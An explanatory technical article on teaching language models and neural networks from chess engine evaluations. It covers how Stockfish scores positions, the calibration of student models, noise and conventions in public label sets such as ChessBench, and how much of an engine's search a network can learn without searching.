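# Teaching Language Models from Chess Engine Evaluations, and the Calibration Problems That Follow

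## What is an engine evaluation, and why use one to teach a language model?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching future positions and scoring them. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are the main examples, and both play far better than any person. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Researchers now use engines' moves and scores to train language models to choose moves and explain in ordinary English why they are good.

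The engine is usually called the teacher and the language model the student. Chess is well suited to studying this arrangement because the teacher has much better information than the student and a computer can check most answers within seconds. Similar arrangements exist in mathematics, science questions and tool use, where a teacher model may be given the correct answer while the student is not. Chess provides most of the evidence on play and explanation, while most measurements of student overconfidence come from those other fields.

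### How an engine reaches a verdict

An engine first lists the legal moves in a position. It then looks at the opponent's replies to each move, the answers to those replies, and so on down to some depth. Finally, it scores the positions at the bottom of this tree and carries the scores back up, assuming each side picks its best move. Each move therefore gets the score of the opponent's best reply to it. Programmers call this minimax search.

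The tree grows quickly. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 sequences, and most later positions offer more choices. According to an estimate in the Stockfish project's FAQ, a program checking every branch would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish gets much deeper by dropping most branches early, searching others only briefly, and following forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn. Because of these shortcuts, Stockfish sometimes finds a short checkmate later than a complete search would.

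Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula that its engineers had written by hand. Stockfish now uses a small neural network that scores a position in less than a millionth of a second. Leela Chess Zero uses a larger network that also produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability and steers the search towards the more probable moves. The evaluation is the score that reaches the top of the tree when the search ends. Engines traditionally give it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage of a pawn and a half, but Stockfish now ties its scale to the chance of winning.

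A real example comes from a programming tutorial, *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021). White has a king on h1, a rook on e6 and six pawns, on b2, b4, c4, f5, g4 and h3. Black has a king on f4, a rook on d2 and only two pawns, on e4 and f6. It is Black's turn. Stockfish's output, put into ordinary chess notation, was this:

| Part of the output | Result |
|---|---|
| Best move | King to g3 |
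| Evaluation | Black mates in 3 |
| Principal variation | Kg3, Rxe4, Rd1+, Re1, Rxe1 mate |

The principal variation is the sequence of best moves the engine expects from both sides. White is four pawns up, but Black can force mate. The quiet king move to g3 covers g2 and h2, so a rook check on the first rank then leads to mate. White can delay it by one move by capturing a pawn and blocking with the rook on e1. If Black gives the check immediately, the white king escapes to g2 or h2. Stockfish searched 143,187 positions in 40 milliseconds to find this result. In a position without a forced mate, the middle row would show a score in centipawns.

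### Strong judges and fluent writers

None of that output explains anything. The paragraph about g2 and h2 is a human's interpretation of five moves. Chess websites use Stockfish's evaluations to add tags such as "blunder" and "brilliant", which the engine itself does not produce. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls engines "silent experts" for this reason. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who says people have lost "the ability to explain why" in the face of the engines.

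Language models have the opposite trouble. They write fluent chess commentary about any position, and the moves they recommend are often poor. How poor is a question for Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. A player rated R can expect this share of the points against an opponent rated S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

A player with a 200-point Elo lead is expected to score about 76%. In 2025, language models were near the bottom of the scale. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 of them against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and most could not beat it consistently. Of the models they then tested against a real engine, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting had the highest rating, about 758.

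The models have improved enormously since then. A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, on the scale of the free chess site Lichess. These figures are rough. Gemini's is based on 13 games and has a 95% range from 2038 to 2449. Ratings also depend on the opponents and conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort is rated 1587 on the leaderboard but 2071 in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues. Either way, a good club player would now have a hard game. But the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, and Stockfish is so far above grandmasters that its developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure.

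The hope is to train a single model that combines the engine's judgement with the language model's ability to put things into words. This looks realistic, at least for playing chess. A small model that Bhaskar and colleagues built around Leela's network, using Stockfish to check its training data, reached a rating of 2697.

### How training changes a language model

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is thus a policy over words, much as Leela's network is a policy over moves. Developers first train the model on an immense body of text, adjusting the parameters to make the word that came next more probable. At this stage, the model has learned chess only from the games and commentary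 in that text, where written analysis that works through a position step by step is scarce.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with the output the model should reproduce. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a four-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of their 900 test puzzles. After they fine-tuned it on 39,609 puzzles with written solutions, it found the right first move in 40.9% of the test puzzles.

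In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of studying written solutions, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. When the scorer is an automatic check, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tang and colleagues had their fine-tuned model attempt each new puzzle 32 times and gave a reward of one when the final move matched Stockfish's and zero otherwise. Accuracy rose to 48.1%. A model that almost never succeeds needs fine-tuning first, because when all 32 attempts at a puzzle fail, there is nothing to reinforce.

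Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher may be a larger language model, an engine, or both in sequence. In search distillation, the student learns to reproduce the results of a search without running one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, whereas in ordinary distillation the student copies the teacher's text. The teacher often has privileged information, which is available during training but not when the student is used. For example, Tang and colleagues used solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash, which had Stockfish's principal variation in its prompt and was told to reason as if it did not know the answer. The student saw only the position, a list of the pieces and the legal moves.

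This also makes it less surprising that the student outperformed its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash. The teacher scores 40.8% on the test puzzles when it works alone, but it had the engine's help when it wrote the training solutions.

### Three uses of an engine's output

Engine output enters the training of a language model in three ways.

- As a label, it is the answer the student learns to reproduce. The endgame above goes in, and "king to g3" is the target.
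- As a reward, it grades what the student produces by itself. The student writes a page of analysis that ends in a move, and gets one point if the move is Kg3 and none if it is the premature rook check.
- As a check on an explanation, it tests whether the words are any use. A player reads the student's advice and plays the endgame accordingly, and the engine scores the position that results. If the advice forgot to mention the rook check on d1, the player may miss the mate, and the score will show it.

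The last example follows the method of Cui and colleagues, who compare a player's results with and without advice. A simpler check filters out bad training text. Bhaskar and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse 15,000 positions and kept an analysis only if its recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, lowered the winning chances by at most ten percentage points. Only 8,602 analyses passed. This check tests only the move, so an analysis that gives a false reason for a good move still passes.

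### Calibration

When a language model explains a chess position, it expresses confidence either as a percentage or through wording such as "wins" or "may be slightly better". The model is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is separate from skill, since a weak player who knows how often he is wrong can be perfectly calibrated.

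Suppose a student model tries to name the best move in ten positions and gives a confidence for each answer. Its confidence is 90% on five positions and 60% on the other five, and it gets three right in each group.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Squared errors, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (five forecasts) | 3 | 2 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 60% (five forecasts) | 3 | 2 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |
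| All ten | 6 | 4 | 2.85 |

The 60% forecasts are well calibrated, but the 90% forecasts are not. The overconfidence gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers, which here is 75% minus 60%, or 15 percentage points.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, with a correct answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The student scores 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. It would have scored 0.24 by saying 60% every time and 0.25 by saying 50%, so its claims of 90% made its score worse than an uninformative forecast would have. The Brier score also improves when a student is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which the gap does not measure. A student with full confidence in the six right answers and none in the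 four wrong ones would score 0.

Expected calibration error is the average distance between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, where forecasts are grouped by stated confidence and larger groups count for more. In the example it equals the gap, 15 points. The two measures differ when some groups are overconfident and others are underconfident. If all five of the 60% forecasts had been right, the gap would be minus 5 points, which looks nearly harmless, but the expected calibration error would be 35 points.

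### The search that the student does not run

An engine's evaluation is the result of a search, but training a language model on the evaluation does not give the model the search itself. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contrasts Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition to reduce what they must consider. Models that reason at length do work through some variations in writing. In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per puzzle, while their own student model used 178.

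Limiting an engine's search shows how much of its strength comes from searching. Bhaskar and colleagues used restricted versions of Stockfish as opponents, all with the same scoring network. Stockfish was rated 1978 with ten positions per move, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. By the Elo formula, the version with 3,000 positions should score about 99% of the points against the version with ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2071 on the same scale, plays roughly as well as Stockfish limited to 100 positions per move.

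Training labels usually come from far longer searches than that. The engine searched 143,187 positions to conclude "Black mates in three", but the label contains only those four words. A student model can learn to write them with complete confidence and still be unable to find the king move in the next endgame of the same kind, because the engine's certainty came from a calculation that the student never made.

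## What does a Stockfish score measure, and when does it mislead as a label?

Stockfish scores are very good estimates, but researchers who train on them usually treat them as the truth about a position. A score depends on how long the engine searched and which version ran, and the result it implies also depends on who plays the rest of the game.

### Where the number comes from

Stockfish uses a faster form of minimax called alpha-beta search. Suppose it has worked out that a knight move guarantees White +0.50. It then considers a bishop move, and the first reply it checks for Black holds White to −0.20. It can skip Black's other replies because White would not choose the bishop move. With 30 moves available at every turn, a complete search eight half-moves deep ends in 656 billion positions. Alpha-beta can reach the same score with about 1.6 million if it tries the best moves first.

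The shortcut is a problem for anyone collecting labels because it gives an exact score for the knight move but only an upper limit of −0.20 for the bishop move. To score every move, researchers must run a separate search for each one or request several lines at once. The Stockfish FAQ advises against requesting more than one line because the extra lines take computation away from finding the best move.

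*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) describes Stockfish's scoring network as shallow, with only four layers. For version 19, the current one, the Stockfish developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a strong Leela network. The Stockfish scores used to train a language model are therefore partly learned from another engine.

Different searches of the same position can give quite different answers. Lichess publishes a large database of Stockfish evaluations, and the sample entry in its documentation has three for one middlegame position with White to move:

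| Positions searched | Depth | Lines requested | Best move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206.8 million | 36 | 1 | Bishop to e4 | +3.11 |
| 93.0 million | 34 | 2 | Bishop to e4 | +2.92 |
| 162.1 million | 31 | 3 | Pawn to h6 | +1.90 |

The search with three lines ranked the bishop move second, at +1.86. A student trained on that search would learn a different move and an advantage smaller by more than a pawn.

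Shallow searches are even less reliable. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) studied a chess variant with 960 starting arrangements of the back-rank pieces, and found that the large advantages Stockfish 17.1 gave at depth 10 were mostly artefacts of the short search. The position that scored highest at depth 30, at +0.81, was not among the top positions at shallow depth, and the top group was still changing between depths 30 and 40. Scores also vary between versions of Stockfish. On one endgame in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, differ by 0.79 pawns, which is enough to change the assessment of the game.

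### From centipawns to chances

Lichess converts centipawns into a winning chance with this formula:

winning chance (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the same formula to label ChessBench, a training set of about 15 billion moves scored by Stockfish 16. It works out as follows:

- At 0 centipawns, the exponential is 1, and 100 / 2 gives 50%.
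- At 100, it is 0.692, and 100 / 1.692 gives 59.1%.
- At 300, it is 0.331, and 100 / 1.331 gives 75.1%.

The curve flattens as the advantage grows. A drop from 0 to −3.00 lowers winning chances by 25 percentage points, while a drop from +10.00 to +7.00 lowers them by fewer than five. This is the main reason to prefer winning chances to centipawns as training targets, since a three-pawn mistake usually matters far more in a level position than in one that is already won.

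*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) derives the constant from human games. It fits the curve to 75,000 data points from games played in June 2022 between players rated at least 2300 on Lichess, with a time control of eight minutes or more. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, so a lead of one pawn can be converted to about 64 rating points. The result makes more sense as an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a point, than as a chance of winning, which is what Lichess calls it. The two players in a level position cannot each win 50% of the time if some of their games end in draws.

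Stockfish has its own model, which its developers fit to games that the engine plays against itself. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, Stockfish has set its scale so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. With the score x in pawns, the model is:

chance of a win = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/s))

Replacing x with −x gives the chance of a loss, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. The spread s depends on how many pieces remain. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), which logs a refit of the model to two million games, s is about 0.2 once the players have exchanged roughly a quarter of the material. With that spread, a score of 0.00 means a 98.7% chance of a draw. At +1.00, wins and draws are equally likely, and at +3.00, the chance of a win is above 99.9%.

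Human grandmasters fall between these two groups. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a blog post by the Lichess user jk_182, started from about 4,500 recent classical games and kept those between closely matched players, at least one of them rated above 2500. The best fit for the constant was 0.007545, which makes the curve about twice as steep as Lichess's. The table gives the expected score for each group, counting a draw as half a point.

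| Stockfish score | Lichess players rated 2300+ | Grandmasters | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 75% |
| +3.00 | 75% | 91% | 100% |

The 91% is somewhat too high, because the fitted curve overestimates grandmasters' results from about +3.00 upwards. Even so, the same score clearly implies different chances for different players, which matters when testing whether a student model is calibrated. A student trained on Lichess percentages will give White 75% at +3.00, which is about right for two strong amateurs. If the tester plays the positions out with Stockfish on both sides, White will win practically all of them, and the student will look underconfident by about 25 points.

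The Lichess formula was also made for an older Stockfish scale. It dates from July 2022, and Stockfish later switched to a scale that gives slightly lower scores for the same positions. Applying the formula to those scores, as Ruoss and colleagues did, should therefore give winning chances that are a little too low. The refit of September 2026 raised scores by more than the earlier change had lowered them. According to Next Chess Move, a position that used to show 0.78 now shows about 1.00, although the engine plays the same. A score of +3.00 would become roughly +3.80, and the Lichess formula would give a winning chance of 80% instead of 75%.

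### Whose play the score assumes

An evaluation forecasts what happens if both sides play like the engine from that position on. The evaluation "Black mates in three" was correct for the rook endgame in the previous section, but only if Black finds the quiet king move. As Lichess points out, Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find.

The same problem can arise in positions with level scores. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines 71 positions that Stockfish scores as equal but in which human results repeatedly favour one side. These positions differed from other equal positions in how much the score changed between depth 12 and depth 28. Changes in the score during search may therefore contain information about difficulty that is missing from the final score. An accurate label can still be a poor forecast of the results of a student model that cannot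 play like Stockfish.

### How often the labels are wrong

Tablebases store the results of perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces, so they give a true answer to compare an engine with. Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 on 17 types of endgame with three to five pieces, counting a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones. The highest rate was 9.6%, in drawn positions with a queen against a rook. Mistakes fell sharply in the four cases where the researchers added a search of up to 400 positions.

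These rates probably overstate the errors in real labels, because real labels come from longer searches and the researchers had set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below its full strength. On the other hand, five-piece endgames are simple. Middlegames have no table of perfect answers, so researchers can only compare one engine search with another.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) checked ChessBench's labels by running Stockfish 17 on 100 boards and measuring how often it chose the move that ChessBench had stored as best. The paper also ran Stockfish 17 on 1,000 puzzles with known solutions.

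| Search depth | Same move as ChessBench | Correct first move in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 97.2% |
| 15 | 62% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 63% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 64% | 99.4% |

With 100 boards, the margin of error is nine or ten points, too small to explain the contrast with the puzzles. In a Lichess puzzle, every move but one makes the position considerably worse, while in an ordinary position several moves may be almost equally good, and small chance differences in the search determine which ranks first. In the three-line search above, the top moves scored +1.90, +1.86 and +1.76, which the Lichess formula converts to win percentages within about one point of each other. When moves tie exactly, Ruoss and colleagues pick one arbitrarily.

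So a student could play as well as Stockfish 17 and match only about 63% of these labels. Rewarding it for naming the stored move would partly reward luck. This is less of a problem for Tang and colleagues, who trained their model on puzzles. In ordinary positions, a score for each move is a better label than the name of the best move, because it shows the student when the second choice is nearly as good.

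Part of the disagreement comes from short searches. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and it reached a rating of 2713 against other programs on Lichess. The same engine reached 2940 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time, and could divide that time unevenly among the moves. How much an engine can search in 50 milliseconds also depends on the chip, so another laboratory cannot reproduce the labels exactly. Some tests search even less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared language models' evaluations with Stockfish scores from depth 10, or depth 12 in one of its test sets.

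A position and its mirror image should have the same score if neither side can castle, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found cases in which Stockfish scored equivalent positions differently.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position that the stronger side cannot win despite a large material advantage, because the defender has closed off every way in. A longer search may not correct the score, because the lines it examines still end with the extra queen or rook on the board, which the network scores as an advantage. To score the position as a draw, the engine would have to detect that the stronger side can never make progress.

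*Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, includes an extreme example of a draw that Stockfish failed to recognise. White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and nine pawns (one more than a real game allows), but the king, queen and rooks are stuck behind their own pawns at the edge of the board. The bishop can move, but it cannot attack the white pawns because it moves on dark squares and they all stand on light ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth without capturing the rooks. If an engine scores such a position as a ten-pawn advantage, the Lichess formula produces a label of 97.5% for the stronger side, when the correct expected score is 50%.

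Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game in which Leela built one from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. The largest network in that study gave the position a 76.3% chance of a draw. The developers of Stockfish 18 report that it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but ChessBench and many other label sets predate it. The known examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many labels in an ordinary training set are wrong because of fortresses.

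### Mates, signs and bins

Other errors appear when researchers turn the engine's output into training data. Forced mates are the most awkward case because Stockfish gives them no centipawn score. *Beyond Accuracy* left such positions out of its accuracy measurements. *Zugwise* (2026), a system that reads handwritten game records, scores a mate in n moves as 10,000 − n centipawns, so a mate in three becomes 9,997. This ranks faster mates above slower ones, but it can conflict with Stockfish's scores for tablebase wins. When Stockfish finds a forced route to a position that a tablebase lists as won, it reports a score just under 200 pawns, or 20,000 centipawns. A data set that combined the two conventions would rank a long endgame win far above a mate in three.

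Ruoss and colleagues set every forced mate for the side to move to 100%. The label is correct, but it removes any reason to prefer the quicker mate. In one game against a human, their smallest model could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6. It checked on d6 instead, which led to mate in five. The model has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch plans on the next turn, and a winning game can end in a draw. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the model's top five moves all scored above 99%.

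The sign of a score is a simpler matter, but getting it wrong does more damage. *Phoenix* (2016), a paper on a chess engine, notes that a positive score favours White in some programs and the player to move in others. Both conventions are still in use. *Zugwise* takes scores from the side to move, while *ChessQA* (2025), a chess test for language models, asks for them from White's point of view. If a programmer confuses the two, every label with Black to move changes sign, and a 75% chance becomes 25%. The mistake is easy to miss because labels near zero hardly change and the overall average may look normal. Comparing the labels with game results separately for White's and Black's turns would expose it. How often such mistakes get into published data is unknown.

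Many projects also sort scores into bins. *ChessQA* asks a language model to choose the closest of five values: −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400. Near the boundary between two bins, using a different search can change the correct answer. The Lichess sample position has a score of +3.11, which is closest to 400, but a shorter search gives +2.92, which is closest to 200.

Narrower bins reduce this problem. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each covering eight or nine centipawns around equality. The top bin starts at about +13 pawns and also contains all the forced mates. They also spread each label over neighbouring bins, so that the student is penalised less for a prediction close to the label than for a distant one. With a small model, increasing the number of bins from 16 to 128 only modestly raised the share of positions in which the model chose the engine's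 best move, from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### The public label sets

Researchers rarely need to run the engine themselves. The largest sets differ mainly in how much searching lies behind each label.

| Label set | Size | Search behind each label |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess evaluations, July 2026 | 394,669,566 positions | Varies, with depth and number of positions given |
| Lichess puzzles, July 2026 | 6,057,356 puzzles | 40 million positions |
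| ChessBench | 15.3 billion moves | 50 milliseconds |

The evaluations come from Stockfish running in the browsers of Lichess analysis board users. They therefore cover positions that somebody wanted to analyse, which may not be typical of ordinary games. Each entry gives the position, the principal variations with their scores, the search depth and the number of positions searched, in thousands. For a single evaluation, Lichess recommends the first line of the deepest search.

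The entries do not identify the version of Stockfish, so a user cannot tell which scores predate a change of scale. They also omit the earlier moves and the counter for the fifty-move rule, either of which can make a winning position a draw. When there is a forced mate, the centipawn field is absent, so a program that fills missing values with zero will label the mate as an equal position. The documentation for a Lichess copy of the data on Hugging Face does not specify whether scores are from White's point of view or that of the player to move. White is to move in its sample entry, so the score would be the same under either convention.

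That copy puts each line of analysis in a separate row. In January 2025 it had 482,004,914 rows for 190,987,505 positions, about 2.5 per position. Lichess' *Positional Datasets* listed 845 million rows by November of that year. The same position can therefore appear several times with different scores and first moves. Researchers who split the rows at random into training and test data will put many positions in both, and the student's test results will look better than they should.

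## How much of an engine's search can be trained into a network that does not search?

The best-known attempt to train a network on Stockfish's scores produced one whose online blitz rating against humans was higher than the median grandmaster's. By the Elo formula, it would score about 9% against the version of Stockfish that supplied its labels. The networks in these experiments choose moves or predict scores and cannot explain anything in English, so the results measure only how much of a search's judgement a network learns.

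### Networks that learn from their own search

In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described a training loop called expert iteration, which they tested on the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search uses the suggestions to find better ones, and the network then trains on what the search found. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better training data. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented the same year, used a loop of this kind to learn chess from the rules alone. QUEEN, a more recent system, applies this kind of loop to written explanations.

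AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a policy p and a value v, a forecast of the result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The loop has five steps.

1. From the current position, the program follows a path of moves down the tree. At each turn it takes the move with the highest total of Q + c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move). Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the policy, and c sets how much the program explores.
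2. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the averages of the moves along the path.
3. After several hundred paths, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in an improved policy, π. The program chooses its move from π.
4. The program plays both sides until the game ends and records the result, z.
5. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, and the new network plays the next batch of games.

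The exploration term in step 1 shrinks as a move collects visits. A move that the policy likes therefore gets a fair trial even if another one looks better at first. In step 5, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first part penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's visits, and the third penalises large parameters. If the network forecasts a result of 0.2 and the player to move wins, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the policy gives three legal moves 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search gives them 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits, the second part is 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the policy matched the visits exactly.

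Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the loop as one in which a model keeps producing stronger, search-assisted versions of itself and then learns to copy them. The search stays in place when the program plays a real game, but it is possible to switch it off. Ruoss and colleagues did so in a tournament:

| Program | Network's policy only | Network's value only | Search of 400 simulations |
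|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value-only players evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result. Adding a search of 400 simulations raises their strength by 440 to 480 Elo points, which gives an expected score of about 93% against the same players without search. So a network trained on years of search results can still gain a great deal from a small search of its own.

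### Copying Stockfish without its search

AlphaZero and Leela learned from their own games. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how closely a network could copy Stockfish 16 from labels alone. To build ChessBench, they took 10 million human games played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish scored each position and every legal move in it, which would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor.

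The student is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads the position as a string of 77 characters. The researchers compared three things it could learn to predict:

| Target | How the student picks a move | Puzzles solved | Matches Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value (the score of a given move) | Scores every legal move and takes the highest | 83.3% | 63.0% |
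| State-value (the score of a position) | Scores the position after every legal move and takes the one worst for the opponent | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Best move | Takes the most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

These figures come from small networks of nine million parameters. The lead of action-values over state-values seems to come from the amount of data, since the same games provide about 30 times as many action-values as either state-values or best moves. When the researchers gave all three students 40 million examples, that lead disappeared, and both value students were about 250 points stronger than the student that copied best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training the move-copying student on a full distribution over moves would recover most of the difference.

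For the main experiment they trained three larger runs on action-values.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

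Memorisation cannot explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occur in the training data and nearly every game leaves known positions after the opening. On puzzles, the largest student almost equals AlphaZero with search (95.6%). In games, it is 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with search and 412 points weaker than its teacher.

The largest student reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations: humans resign lost positions that programs play on, humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The student also had Stockfish's help in finishing won games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because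 nobody has tested one at classical time controls.

Increasing the network from 136 to 270 million parameters did little to close the gap, adding only 40 points. In a test with the small network, giving the teacher, Stockfish, ten times as long per move made no clear difference to puzzle accuracy, which went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The small network apparently could not use the better labels. The number of layers mattered much more. With the total parameter count held fixed, a network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 solved 81.3%, but 32 layers brought no further gain.

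A network runs through a fixed number of layers in order, and each layer allows one more step of calculation, so every position gets the same number of steps. A search can continue for as long as a position requires. This difference plausibly explains the remaining gap, though the experiment does not prove it.

### Why the student predicts bins

ChessBench's students predict a score by giving a probability to each of 128 bins and averaging the bins, weighted by those probabilities. The more obvious method is to have the network output a single number and to penalise the squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, argue for the binned method in reinforcement learning generally. They found that it copes better with noisy targets and works better as networks grow.

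To smooth each label over neighbouring bins, Farebrother and colleagues recommend a method called HL-Gauss. It replaces the single correct bin with a bell curve centred on the exact score. Each bin's target is the area of the curve that lies over it:

target for a bin = F(upper edge) − F(lower edge)

F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution whose mean is the exact score. In ChessBench, the standard deviation is three quarters of a bin's width. A label of 60% lies in the bin from 59.4% to 60.2%. That bin gets 46% of the weight, the one above it 34% and the one below it 13%. The rest is spread over bins further away.

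Ruoss and colleagues measured what each change added, again with the small network:

| Training method | Puzzles solved | Matches Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 80.8% | 58.9% |
| Bins without smoothing | 80.6% | 61.9% |
| Bins with smoothing | 82.0% | 61.8% |

Bins clearly helped the student choose Stockfish's move. Smoothing the bins did not improve move choice further. It added 1.4 points on the puzzles, but with 1,000 puzzles that gain could be due to chance. Farebrother and colleagues report a larger effect in a network with 270 million parameters, where smoothed bins narrowed the gap to Stockfish by 70%.

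### Letting the student search

If a network cannot learn all of an engine's search, it can be allowed to do some searching itself. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They built a network called a multi-action-value model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini language models. It learned only from game records and engine scores written as text, so it cannot hold a conversation.

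The training data contain 3.1 billion chess positions and 54.3 billion action-values from Stockfish 16, along with data for three other games. Stockfish had one second to evaluate most positions and 15 seconds for some. A typical training example begins with a position and a move. The model writes out the new position, lists legal moves with a symbol showing which of 64 bins each move's score falls into, and ends with the best move. One response therefore replaces about 30 separate evaluations.

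The researchers shuffled the order of the moves in the training examples because, in a fixed order, a model could not go back to a move it had skipped and might learn to copy the scores of neighbouring moves. Ending with the best move also eliminated the aimless play in won positions seen in ChessBench's student models. The model tracks the board reliably. Its chosen move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and 99.6% of randomly generated ones.

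The probabilities over the bins show when the model is unsure. In one position where White is a pawn down, it gives a safe rook move a winning chance of 40–45%, with little spread. For a bishop sacrifice on h7, which is Stockfish's choice, it puts substantial probability on low, equal and high scores. Choosing moves by the average of each move's distribution gave a rating of 2923, compared with 2875 for choosing by the peak. The labels are Stockfish's scores, not game results, so the spread describes uncertainty about what Stockfish's score would be.

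Without search, the model did no better at standard chess than the largest ChessBench student, which was rated 2926 in the same tournament, even though the model had ten times as many parameters and about three and a half times as many chess labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the larger model also had to track the board and learn other games, but it provides no evidence that size alone will replace search.

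In external search, an ordinary program runs an AlphaZero-style search and the model supplies everything else, including the legal moves and the position after each one. If the model writes something malformed, the program discards that branch. Strength rose steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Rating | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
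| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

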